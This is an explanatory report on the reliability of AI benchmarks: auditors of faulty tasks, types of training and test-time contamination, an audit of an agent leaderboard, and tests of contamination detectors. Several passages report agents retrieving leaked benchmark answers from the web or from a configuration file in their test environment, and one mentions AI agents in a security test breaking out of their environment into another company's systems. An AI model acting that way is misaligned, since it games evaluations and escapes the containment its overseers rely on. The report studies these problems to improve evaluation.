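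### Checking findings by hand

Wang and colleagues also had people review a sample of the findings directly. Of 56 major findings from static mode, the reviewers confirmed 73% in full and 91% when partial matches counted. (An appendix gives the number of findings as 54, but no whole number out of 54 rounds to 73%.) For 30 minor findings, the rates were 63% and 83%. The rates were higher for trajectory mode, at 92% and 96%, but all 25 of those findings came from SWE-bench Verified.

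Some of the disagreements are about judgement more than fact. In one task from the agent benchmark Toolathlon, the agent must give the source of each of 20 AI models and is told to prefer official websites. For one model, the scorer accepts only a personal copy of the code on GitHub. The auditor called this a major evaluation fault, but the reviewer disagreed.

Buchanan and colleagues ran a more complete check on their own auditor, which uses a similar method. They applied it to 34 tasks from a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks, and a separate team reviewed every task, including those the auditor had not flagged. The team confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 flagged tasks, a precision of 86%. It also found faults the auditor had missed, such as a wrong reference answer in a biology benchmark and a question with two plausible answers.

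The Stanford AI Lab describes a method that flags suspicious questions without reading them, by looking for unusual statistical patterns in how models answer each one. A language model and human experts then review the flagged questions. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed. The 84% figure is a best case, so it does not show that the method beats Auto Benchmark Audit.

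### Correcting the 25.7%

If only 73% of major findings are right, the share of tasks with a real major fault should be lower than 25.7%. The simplest correction multiplies the two:

25.7% × 0.73 ≈ 19%, or 25.7% × 0.91 ≈ 23% with partial matches.

This is only a rough guide, partly because the precision is per finding while the rate is per task. The auditor reported an average of 1.6 major faults in each task where it found any, and a task with two findings is faulty if either one is right. If the auditor's errors were independent, a task with two findings would be faulty with probability 1 − 0.27² ≈ 0.93. If 41% of these tasks had one finding and 59% had two, which matches the average, about 85% of them would be faulty and the corrected rate would be 22%. In practice, two findings on one task may rest on the same misreading, in which case the second adds little evidence that the task is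 faulty.

The sample is also small and unrepresentative. With 56 findings, the 95% interval for precision is about 61% to 85%. The findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues list counts for 11 of these, in which the auditor found major faults in 14% of tasks, compared with 25.7% overall.

The simple correction also removes false alarms without adding the faults that the auditor missed. A fuller version divides by recall:

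true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

In the earlier example of 100 tasks, this gives 20% × 0.60 / 0.80 = 15%, which matches the experts' count. With 73% precision and Auto Benchmark Audit's three recall figures, the estimate for all 168 benchmarks ranges from 23% to 30%. These recall figures come from only three benchmarks and include minor faults, so the range is no more reliable than the 19%. But it shows that the true rate could well be higher than 25.7%, even if a quarter of the findings are wrong.

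### Why removing tasks raises scores

Wang and colleagues report that removing faulty tasks raises average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which they take as evidence that such tasks distort measured ability. These figures appear to be percentage points and to reflect the removal of tasks with either major or minor faults. When only tasks with major faults were removed, the 15 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified gained about 5 points.

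But removing any set of hard tasks raises scores, even if the tasks are sound. Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 tasks, and someone removes 15 hard, sound tasks, 3 of which the model had solved. The model's score rises from 75% to 84.7% (72 of 85).

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues test a related objection, that the trajectory auditor might simply treat failures as faults because it sees whether an agent passed. If so, it should rarely find faults in tasks that the agent passed. But on most of the benchmarks they compared, it reported major faults in passed tasks about as often as the static auditor did, or more often.

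This rules out that the auditor's extra findings are just relabelled failures, but it does not show that the rise in scores comes from real faults. The auditor could still find faults much more often in failed tasks than in passed ones. A stronger test would remove equally hard tasks in which the auditor found no faults and check whether scores rise by as much.

Repairing the tasks and rerunning the models is better still, and Buchanan and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench 2. The average pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds about 4 points to the overall score across all 89 tasks. That is less than half the gain Wang and colleagues got by removing tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different models and changed different sets of tasks, and some repairs also gave agents more time or memory.

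The smaller gain is expected, because removing a task has the same effect on the average as assuming that the model would pass it as often as it passes the rest, and many repaired tasks are still too hard for that. Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. The largest rise, from 5% to 80%, was on a programming task where the old test rejected any solution that left an extra file beside the source code. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, was on a task where a broken environment had let wrong outputs pass.

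Repairs that the ScienceAgentBench team made after BenchGuard's findings also moved scores both ways, by between −1.9 and +2.0 points for some small models.

The effect on rankings is also modest. When Wang and colleagues removed every faulty task from SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places. Another climbed from 15th to 7th, but only half a percentage point, or two or three tasks, separated those two places. In the repaired Terminal-Bench, none of the 19 agents moved more than three places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

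### Precision in safety and medicine

None of the 12 benchmarks in the manual check tests safety or medicine, the two domains with the highest fault rates. The auditor may well be less precise in those domains than in mathematics. A reviewer can often check a disputed mathematical answer by working through the problem, but many of the faults in safety benchmarks concern whether a rubric or a model judge is fair.

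BenchGuard raised false alarms on BixBench. In 48 of its 272 unmatched findings, it objected to scientific choices that experts could defend, and in 112 it criticized the scoring without showing that the scoring would do any harm. An auditor could also mistake professional conventions in medical benchmarks for missing information.

If an auditor raises false alarms at the same rate everywhere, its precision, the share of its findings that are right, will be higher in domains where real faults are more common. The reported rates alone don't show whether safety benchmarks have more faults or the auditor raises more false alarms about them.

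MedChain, ClinBench and CGBench account for about half of the medical tasks with major faults, and the auditor found such faults in more than 80% of the tasks it examined from each. Rates that high suggest that a single cause affects nearly every task, such as a defect in a shared scoring script or a mistake by the evidence collector. The auditor could therefore be either right or wrong about almost all of these tasks. We would learn more from having an expert check a few tasks from each of these benchmarks than from another random sample of findings.

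The gap between safety and mathematics would disappear if the auditor's precision in safety fell to about 23%, meaning that more than three in four of its findings there were wrong. With a precision of 73% in mathematics, the corrected rate there is 13.2% × 0.73 ≈ 9.6%, and matching it in safety would take a precision of 9.6 / 42.2 ≈ 23%. This assumes that the auditor misses the same share of faults in both domains. A drop to 50% would still shrink the gap, since the rate in safety would then be 21%, roughly twice the rate in mathematics instead of three times.

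## How answers can reach a model: nine agent benchmark set-ups

A score can mislead even when every task in a benchmark is sound, because the model may have got the answers without solving the tasks. The usual defence is to keep the test questions private. Angulo and colleagues argue that this stops only one of five types of contamination, and they order the types by which remedies fail to stop them.

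### Five types of contamination

Direct contamination means that the test questions and their answers are in the model's training data, as when a web crawl picks up a public benchmark. Reworded and translated questions count too. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions, which text-matching filters miss, raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. Keeping a test private prevents direct contamination, but it is hard to do because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer. Angulo and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers who tested closed models through web interfaces exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

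Derivative contamination occurs when a model has trained on the material used to write a benchmark's questions. For example, if researchers build a private genetics benchmark from published case reports, a model that has never seen the questions may still have trained on the reports. It can then recall the link between a patient's symptoms and a gene instead of working it out. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this, because the reports were already public. A better remedy is to write questions whose answers do not appear in any single source.

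Temporal contamination is still possible. A question might give only the evidence available before anyone knew which gene caused a disease, and ask the model to predict the gene. A model trained after the discovery can recall the answer from its training, even if the question is new and its sources don't contain the answer. Only questions that nobody could answer when training ended avoid this problem.

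Distributional contamination occurs when a test question is new but the model has trained on others with the same pattern. A model may have trained on thousands of problems like the one about the baker's rolls, which require multiplying two numbers and subtracting a third. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models that score well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. An evaluator can check for this by rewriting the questions without changing the ability they require, and reporting the scores on both versions.

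Acquired contamination happens during the test. An agent may find the answer in the files of its test environment or on the web, or may break out of the environment to look for it. Even a benchmark written from entirely new material is exposed if the agent can reach a copy of the answers.

Whether prior knowledge counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. Prior knowledge of the case reports spoils a test of reasoning about genes, but it is a fair way to do well on a test of medical knowledge. The boundary is least clear for distributional contamination, which Angulo and colleagues admit is close to a general failure of construct validity.

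### Answers found during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often agents find benchmark answers on the web. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. In the logs, they found that each agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions. When they blocked the site and reran those questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, these copies added about 0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points to the overall score. This estimate is probably too low, because other sites may also hold copies. But it is small compared with even the narrow lead that Han and colleagues give as an example, 2.2 points between two OpenAI models.

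How often an agent finds a question together with its answer varies greatly between benchmarks and between agents. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks, including MedMCQA and MedQA, which are both made from medical exams. It retrieved both the question and its answer for 24% of MedMCQA questions but only 2.7% of MedQA questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

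Their headline result, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where its searches turned up no links to dataset or exam sites. But these are different sets of questions, and one may be harder. The detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, where leaked answers were far more common, the same comparison suggests that contamination lowered the score by 2.9 points. Han and colleagues avoided comparing different sets of questions by rerunning the same ones with the source blocked.

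Coding and hacking tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by looking up a solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models tested, succeeded this way. Agents also found an answer in a configuration file inside the test environment, so cutting off the internet would not have removed every answer.

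The same benchmark can therefore be clean in one run and contaminated in the next, depending on the model, its tools and what it searches for. A benchmark's author can't rule this out in advance for every user. Angulo and colleagues conclude that each published score should come with a record of acquired contamination. It should state whether the agent had network access, whether someone had removed answers from the environment, whether anyone reviewed the transcripts, and whether anything outside the run monitored its boundary. Outside monitoring matters because isolation can fail. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a security test broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems.

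An evaluator may also enter "unknown", which is often the only honest answer for training data. It is easy to fill in the form too generously. In one of Angulo and colleagues' own examples, the evaluator marks acquired contamination as controlled although nothing monitored the boundary, so by their rule the entry should be "unknown".

Two outside coders read 41 documents to see what evaluators disclose now: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish about their models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. They looked only at the first capability score in each, so that a report on fifty tests was comparable with a report on one. Of the 38 documents left after exclusions, two fully reported a control against direct contamination. In 21 of the 38, the model could reach outside information during the test, and only one of those fully reported any control against acquired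 contamination. No document addressed all five types of contamination.

### Three channels in nine set-ups

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for ways that answers could reach a model in Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compares agents on nine benchmarks and has paused adding new models. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe the leaderboard's first 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Yang and colleagues audited nine configurations, each consisting of one benchmark and the harness or harnesses the leaderboard uses for it.

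They considered three channels through which answers can reach a model. Training-time exposure is possible only if the tasks and their solutions were public, someone could match one to the other, and they appeared early enough to be in the model's training data. Evaluation-time retrieval is possible only if the agent has a search tool, the prompt contains something it could search for, and nothing blocks the search. Pipeline leakage occurs when the harness itself puts answers or hidden test information where they don't belong, such as in the agent's prompt. In Angulo and colleagues' terms, the last two channels lead to acquired contamination, because the answer arrives during the run.

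Each channel gets one of four codes. "Open" means Yang and colleagues found evidence for every condition or confirmed an incident. "Partial" means they found evidence for only some of the conditions. "Closed" requires complete evidence that the channel is blocked, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence either way. Missing evidence, such as run logs that nobody kept, can't support a "closed" code.

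All nine configurations were partial for training-time exposure. The other results were:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Retrieval | Pipeline leakage | Confirmed incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Use websites | Open | Unknown | Not established |
| AssistantBench | Research questions on the web | Open | Open | Yes |
| GAIA | Combine search and reasoning | Open | Unknown | Not established |
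| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce published computations | Open | Partial | Not established |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyse scientific data | Partial | Partial | None found |
| SciCode | Write scientific code | Open | Open | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix software bugs | Open | Unknown | Not established |
| USACO | Solve programming contest problems | Open | Open | Yes, in an earlier version |
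| τ-bench (airline) | Serve airline customers | Partial | Open | Yes |

None of the 27 assessments was "closed". This is weaker evidence of contamination than it sounds, because the coding rule makes "closed" very hard to reach. Whether tasks appeared early enough to be in the training data depends on the model, and Yang and colleagues marked this condition as unknown for every configuration. That is the main reason all nine benchmarks were coded "partial" for training-time exposure, even though Online Mind2Web, unlike the other eight, has no public answers to memorize.

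All four confirmed incidents were pipeline leakage, and the one in τ-bench is the best documented. Kapoor and colleagues used an agent from the benchmark's official code that is given a few worked examples at the start. After they had spent about $1,000 on runs, an automated search of the logs revealed that the examples included tasks from the test. They discarded all results from that agent, so the incident is evidence of a fault in the benchmark's code but not of an inflated leaderboard score.

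Yang and colleagues did not establish a retrieval incident in any configuration, partly because they did not treat evidence from one harness as evidence about another. Agents using a general-purpose harness are recorded as visiting copies of GAIA 29 times, but the audited configuration uses a different harness, so Yang and colleagues left its incident status open. The lack of an established incident is harder to explain for AssistantBench. Kapoor and colleagues used the same kind of browser agent on that benchmark and report eight cases in which agents found a correct answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In at least two of these cases the agent carried on without using the answer, so finding an answer does not always mean benefiting from it, but the cases do show that agents can reach answers this way in practice.

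Yang and colleagues also tested how easy it is to find answers to SWE-bench tasks. They chose 20 tasks and ran two web searches for each, one for the task's identifier and one for a ten-word phrase from its text. Of the 40 searches, 35 returned a page linked to the task among the top ten results. Seven led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. The searches used one search service on one day and did not involve an agent.

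### Comparing benchmark tasks with matched controls

A channel can be open without a model having used it. One way to check for exposure during training is to compare a model's performance on benchmark tasks with its performance on similar tasks outside the benchmark. *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, by Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, found that models were much better at naming the file that needs fixing on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from other projects. Memory is a plausible explanation, particularly as OpenAI has published its own evidence of memorized fixes. But people chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for their clear bug reports, which also make the right file easier to guess.

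*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests whether a model remembers the same benchmark, without using a comparison group. Researchers give the model a task's identifier and a fragment of the bug report, then reveal the rest in stages while grading what it recalls, from file names up to the text of the fix.

Yang and colleagues instead paired each benchmark task with a control, a bug fix from the same project but not in SWE-bench. Programmers had merged the two fixes within a year of each other. The number of files changed could differ by at most one, and the length of the bug reports by at most 200 words. The researchers used each control only once and chose all the pairs before seeing any model's answers. They found controls for 199 of the 200 benchmark tasks they started with.

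The model saw the project's name and the bug report, had no tools, and named up to three files. Many reports mention the correct file, and this was about as common in the benchmark (32%) as among the controls (29%). Yang and colleagues removed the 98 pairs in which either report did so. They removed one more pair because both of its tasks concerned the same bug, which left 100.

They measured the gap as the mean paired difference:

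Δ = (1/n) Σ [Y(bᵢ) − Y(cᵢ)],

where n is the number of pairs, bᵢ is the benchmark task in pair i and cᵢ is its control. Y is 1 if the model's guesses include a correct file and 0 otherwise. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71 of the benchmark tasks and 61 of the controls, so Δ = (71 − 61) / 100 = 0.10, or 10.0 points.

To estimate the uncertainty in the gap, they drew 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap 10,000 times in this way. For GPT-4.1, the middle 95% of the results ran from −3 to +23 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was 7 points, with an interval from −7 to +21. The data are therefore compatible with both no gap and a large one. With the same gap and spread, about 170 pairs would have been enough to exclude zero from the interval for GPT-4.1.

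That calculation treats the pairs as independent, although pairs from the same project may be similar. When Yang and colleagues weighted the ten projects equally, GPT-4.1's gap was 10.9 points and the interval widened to between −12 and +33. On a stricter measure that counts only the model's first guess, the original method gave a gap of 16 points and an interval that barely excluded zero, but with equal weighting the interval included zero.

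Even a clear gap would not have measured memorization. The controls are public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may remember them too, which would make the gap too small. If the benchmark's reports are clearer than the controls, the gap would be too large. The benchmark reports in the pairs that passed screening also averaged only 172 words, compared with 328 in the pairs removed, so the result is weak evidence about longer reports.

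### A scorer that failed its own test

In a more demanding probe, Yang and colleagues gave the model the bug report and the name of a file to change, and asked it to write the key part of the fix. The scorer counted an answer as a reproduction only if it contained an exact copy of a long, distinctive line by the original programmer, because a model that produces such a line has probably seen it before. Only 42 pairs had a suitable line on both sides and passed the other checks. Across both models, 3 of 168 answers were counted as reproductions.

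Two of the authors then read a sample of the answers without knowing which came from the benchmark. They agreed that five contained something specific to the original fix. The scorer had flagged only one of these, and its other two flags were false alarms, so its recall in the sample was 1/5 and its precision 1/3. With so few cases, the true values could be much higher or lower.

Before looking at the models' results, the researchers decided to rely on this probe only if they found positive evidence that the scorer worked. They found none, so they drew no conclusion from the probe. Without this check, 3 flags in 168 answers would have looked like evidence that models rarely reproduce fixes.

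### How far the coders agreed

Both audits depend on people reading documents and assigning codes. In Yang and colleagues' leaderboard audit, two of the authors made 117 judgments each and agreed on 90, or 77%. In the audit of 41 documents, raw agreement between the two outside coders was 65%, and their median kappa across eight questions was 0.21. Kappa is not directly comparable with raw agreement, and Yang and colleagues give no kappa because their questions had different sets of possible answers. They also had the advantage of coding with a scheme they had designed themselves.

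The 77% also combines very different levels of agreement. The authors agreed on all nine codes for training-time exposure, but all nine were "partial". They agreed on six of nine codes for retrieval, six of nine for pipeline leakage, and only four of nine judgments about incidents. If each had assigned the retrieval codes at random in their final proportions, seven "open" and two "partial", they would have agreed (7/9)² + (2/9)² ≈ 65% of the time. Their actual agreement was 67%, so kappa would be about 0.04. The same calculation for pipeline leakage gives about 0.48. Nine configurations are too few for precise estimates, but other coders could easily assign different codes, particularly for retrieval.

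In Angulo and colleagues' study, ten of the coders' 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination were over whether it was possible at all in a given test. An author later decided that it was possible in all ten cases. A clarification sent to both coders during the study did not resolve these disagreements. Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the loosely worded rule with a step-by-step procedure, which nobody has tested yet.

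Such labels are most useful as pointers to evidence. Anyone can check the τ-bench code to see whether the examples contain test tasks, regardless of how the coders labelled it. Totals and rankings built from the labels deserve less trust. For example, 5% of documents fully reported a control against acquired contamination after an author settled the disputed codes, but the share would have been 0% if every dispute had been settled one way and 45% if every dispute had been settled the other way.

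## Testing the detectors of training-data contamination

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check it for benchmark material. Researchers have built detectors that infer exposure from a model's behaviour. Most look for direct contamination, one of Angulo and colleagues' five types. Researchers can test a detector by running it on models whose training data is public and counting how often it is right.

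### How the detectors work

An auditor who has the training data can search it for long strings of words from the benchmark. A match is direct evidence of exposure. But this text-overlap method can miss reworded questions and, as *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes, copies in other languages.

Other detectors use the probability that a language model assigns to each next token of a text. Training on the text tends to raise these probabilities. Auditors need access to them, which many closed models don't give. The simplest detector averages the probabilities over a question. Min-K% Prob averages only those of the least likely tokens, since an unseen text usually contains a few surprising words. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this method works well on exact copies and less well on paraphrases. A variant compares the original order of a benchmark's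 questions with a shuffled one, because a model trained on the file may assign the original order a higher probability. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) states that this variant has an exact guarantee on false alarms.

The signal from a single question is weak, so LLM Dataset Inference pools a whole set. The auditor needs the suspect questions and a reference set, which must contain questions of the same kind that the model has certainly not seen. Part of each set is used to fit a linear model that combines several probability-based measures into one score, where lower means more like training data. The auditor then applies a t-test to the remaining questions:

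t = (mean reference score − mean suspect score) / standard error of the difference.

If the one-sided p-value is below 0.1, the auditor concludes that the model was trained on the suspect set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is a version for auditors who have no reference set. A small language model writes imitations of the suspect texts, and these serve as the reference set.

An auditor who can only ask a model questions and read its answers can test for contamination by altering the tasks. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a detector that cuts off a model's step-by-step reasoning and treats a severe drop in performance on reference data as a sign of contamination. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for improved performance instead. They delete parts of each question, reword it and add noise, then combine several damaged versions.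 A model that does better on these than on the intact question may be recalling the benchmark from fragments. They report such gains in many models, but they used only 100 questions, and a score near 80% on that many questions has a standard error of 4 points. The gains may also occur because several versions of a question give the model several chances to understand it.

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs token probabilities but no reference set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that a few examples from an unfamiliar dataset help a model predict the next one. If the model already knows the dataset, the examples add little and can disrupt what it has memorized. For each text x, the auditor computes

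Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after an example from the same dataset − average log-probability of x alone.

The CoDeC score is the share of texts for which Δ is negative. If the example lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign.

### Twenty-five models with known training data

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tests the contamination detectors LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC on three tasks, using 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

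Task 1 used four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The detectors had to distinguish training texts from held-out texts in four parts of the Pile. The task used only 2,000 documents from each part, which is closer to the size of a benchmark than a training corpus.

Task 2 used three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data. That data includes the training questions of GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems, but not its test questions. It contains no questions from MMLU or from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. The detectors had to flag only the GSM8K training questions.

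Task 3 used seven medical models and eleven versions of PLLuM, a family of Polish models. Zarzecki and colleagues labelled questions as seen or unseen based on the datasets the developers had used for fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than a fully public training corpus, because some of these models build on Meta's Llama, whose original training data is not public. A medical exam question labelled "unseen" may have been in that data.

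| Detector | Task 1: Pythia | Task 2: OLMo 2 | Task 3: medical and Polish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28/32 | 12/18 | 65/94 | 105/144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12/32 | 13/15 | not run | 25/47 |
| CoDeC | 16/32 | 9/18 | 46/94 | 71/144 |
| All three | 56/96 | 34/51 | 111/188 | 201/335 |
| Always answering "not trained" | 48/96 | 42/51 | 130/188 | 220/335 |

The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Always answering "not trained" would have been right more often, in 220 cases (last row, derived from the study's tables), because the model had trained on the data in only about a third of the cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference detected only one of the three real exposures in Task 2, although it seems to do well there. CoDeC's total is low partly because scores between 60% and 80% count as inconclusive, and the study treats inconclusive results as failures.

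Precision and recall are more informative than the share of correct answers. LLM Dataset Inference, the best of the three detectors, found 23 of the 48 real exposures, a recall of 48%. It also raised 14 false alarms, so its precision was 23/37, or 62%.

### False alarms from differences in content

All 14 false alarms came from three datasets. Six were in Task 2, where LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP for every size of OLMo 2, although the models had trained on neither. The reference set in each case was the benchmark's own test questions, which its creators may have written or selected differently from the training questions.

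The t-test only detects that the two sets of scores differ. Suppose the training questions use slightly plainer language, so that any model finds them easier to predict, and the scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 questions in each set,

t = 0.1 × √(1,000 / 2) ≈ 2.2,

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.013. The auditor would report exposure even though the model had seen neither set. Collecting more questions would make this worse. With 10,000 in each set, t would be about 7.

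The other eight false alarms show the effect even more clearly. PLLuM's developers used one dataset to align some versions of the model with human preferences. LLM Dataset Inference flagged this dataset for all eleven versions, but the counts of correct answers imply that only three had trained on it. A test that gives the same result whether or not a model trained on the dataset is probably responding to the data. An auditor can check for this by running the same test on a model that can't have seen the suspect dataset, such as one released before the benchmark existed.

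Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the search for a reference set by generating imitations, but these have a similar problem because they can be told apart from real texts. Zarzecki and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could do this using the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real text above a randomly chosen imitation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With 2,000 documents, the classifier reached 0.79 to 0.90 from the text alone, so signs of memorization could improve its score only slightly. When the imitations came from a generator trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 of 32. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

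### Why CoDeC's results differ so much

Zawalski and colleagues report that CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999 across 13 models. In the 25-model study, which tested it on a different distinction, it was right about half the time. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki et al., 2026), which shares some authors with the 25-model study, later tested CoDeC under conditions close to those Zawalski and colleagues used.

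| Study | Seen data | Unseen data | CoDeC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zawalski and colleagues | Parts of a known training corpus | Data published after training | AUC 0.999 |
| Lau and colleagues | Parts of a known training corpus | Data published after training | AUC 0.961 |
| Zarzecki and colleagues, Task 1 | Training texts from the Pile | Held-out texts from the Pile | 16 of 32 correct |
| Zarzecki and colleagues, Task 2 | GSM8K training questions | GSM8K test questions, MMLU, DROP | 9 of 18 correct |

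In Task 1, CoDeC gave a score above 80% to every set of Pile texts, whether or not the model had trained on it. For web pages from the Pile, the scores were 86% to 88% on training texts and 84% to 86% on held-out ones. CoDeC therefore seems to measure how familiar a model is with a kind of text. Zawalski and colleagues had similarly found that after they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions the model had never seen. They warn that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data.

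This familiarity matters because a model that specializes in MMLU-style questions may do better on MMLU than its general knowledge would suggest. But familiarity doesn't show whether the test questions leaked. GSM8K's developers, for example, published training questions for people to use, and training a model on only those is legitimate.

The near-perfect separation may also be partly due to differences in content. Texts published after training differ from older ones in topic and style, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge about their own unseen data. Zawalski and colleagues provide better evidence with fine-tuning experiments that compared scores on the same dataset before and after training on it. Scores rose above 90% every time. But those models were trained on one dataset at a time, while GSM8K was only part of OLMo 2's training data. CoDeC's score on the GSM8K training questions was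 86% for the smallest OLMo 2 model, 56% for the middle one and 17% for the largest, although all three had trained on them. Zawalski and colleagues also found very low scores in the largest models, which they take as a sign that those models generalize instead of memorizing. The OLMo 2 scores suggest another explanation, that CoDeC misses exposure in larger models.

A mediocre detector can also have a high AUC. AUC measures how well the detector's scores rank datasets, but an auditor has to pick a threshold. In Lau and colleagues' test, the detector caught 70% of the seen datasets at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms.

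Lau and colleagues also built a version of CoDeC for models that don't reveal token probabilities. It asks the model for the next token with and without examples, and counts how often the examples change whether the answer is right. It worked about as well as CoDeC on open models, but less well on five leading models that the researchers could reach only through their companies' interfaces. Two Claude models mostly replied in conversation instead of continuing the text. For the other three, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, datasets they had probably seen in training got scores close to those of new material from 2026. The researchers think capable models predict so many tokens correctly without examples that adding examples changes few results.

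### Detection in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, are even harder to check for contamination. The auditor usually has only a benchmark's questions and answers, while the model may have been trained on full solutions that the auditor has not seen.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) exposed models to benchmark questions at two stages. They used a random half of each of six benchmarks and kept the other half as the reference set, so a systematic difference in content between the halves can't explain their results. They tested ten detectors, but not CoDeC.

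In the first stage, an ordinary language model was exposed to the benchmarks while it was learning to reason. The best detector then had an average AUC of 0.89, and one based on average token probability had 0.75. After the model went through further training of a kind common for reasoning models, these fell to 0.80 and 0.61. Exposure still raised the model's benchmark scores. The exposed model scored 8.8 points higher than an unexposed one before the further training, and 5.0 points higher when both had gone through it. Wang and colleagues put the remaining advantage at 7.1 points, but they compare the exposed model with an unexposed one that had skipped the further training.

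In the second stage, they exposed finished reasoning models to half of each benchmark as the last step of training. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, depending on the model. Most detectors did little better than chance, and the best one from the first stage averaged an AUC of about 0.60. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen half as on the exposed half, so there was almost no difference to detect.

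Some of these benchmarks have only 30 questions, so the results for any single benchmark are very noisy, but the averages show the same pattern. Later training does not always weaken detection. When Lau and colleagues tested for texts from the original training corpus, fine-tuning left their detector's AUC unchanged or slightly higher in every model family except OLMo. A developer who is not trying to hide anything may still produce a model on which these tests fail, just by training it in the usual way.

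### Invalid comparisons and samples that are too small

A detector may find no contamination because the model is clean or because there was too little data to detect it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) separates the problem of too little data from that of an invalid comparison, in which the reference set differs from the suspect set. More data helps with the first problem but can't fix the second.

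They propose four checks of validity. First, a classifier that sees only the texts, and nothing from the model, should not be able to tell the suspect set from the reference set. Second, scores on clean texts should stay much the same from one training run to another. Third, the scores of seen and unseen texts should not depend on how much of the benchmark the model saw. Fourth, several rewordings of one question should count as a single observation. In their first large experiment, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a text-only classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.95, so they redid the work by splitting single collections at random and training models on one half.

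For comparisons that pass, what matters is the fraction of the benchmark that the model saw, α, and how strongly exposure shows up in the detector's score. They measure the latter with

e = |mean score of seen tasks − mean score of unseen tasks| / standard deviation for unseen tasks.

To have an 80% chance of detecting exposure with a one-sided test at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly

m ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (α × e))²

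tasks. Halving the exposed fraction means that the auditor needs four times as many. Shihab and colleagues prove that no detector can escape this scaling, although a better one has a larger e.

Consider an auditor who compares only right and wrong answers. Suppose a model saw 10% of a benchmark's tasks, and exposure raises its success on those tasks by 40 percentage points. Across the whole benchmark, the average gap is only 0.10 × 40 = 4 points. If the model solves about 60% of comparable unseen tasks, the number of tasks needed in each group, for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

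n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.04² ≈ 2,350.

The formula from Shihab and colleagues gives about 930 tasks for the same case, because it assumes that the auditor knows the exact success rate on unseen tasks and tests for a gap in only one direction. Estimating that rate from an equally large reference group doubles the figure to about 1,850, and using a two-sided test accounts for the remaining difference. Even 1,850 tasks is more than the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K.

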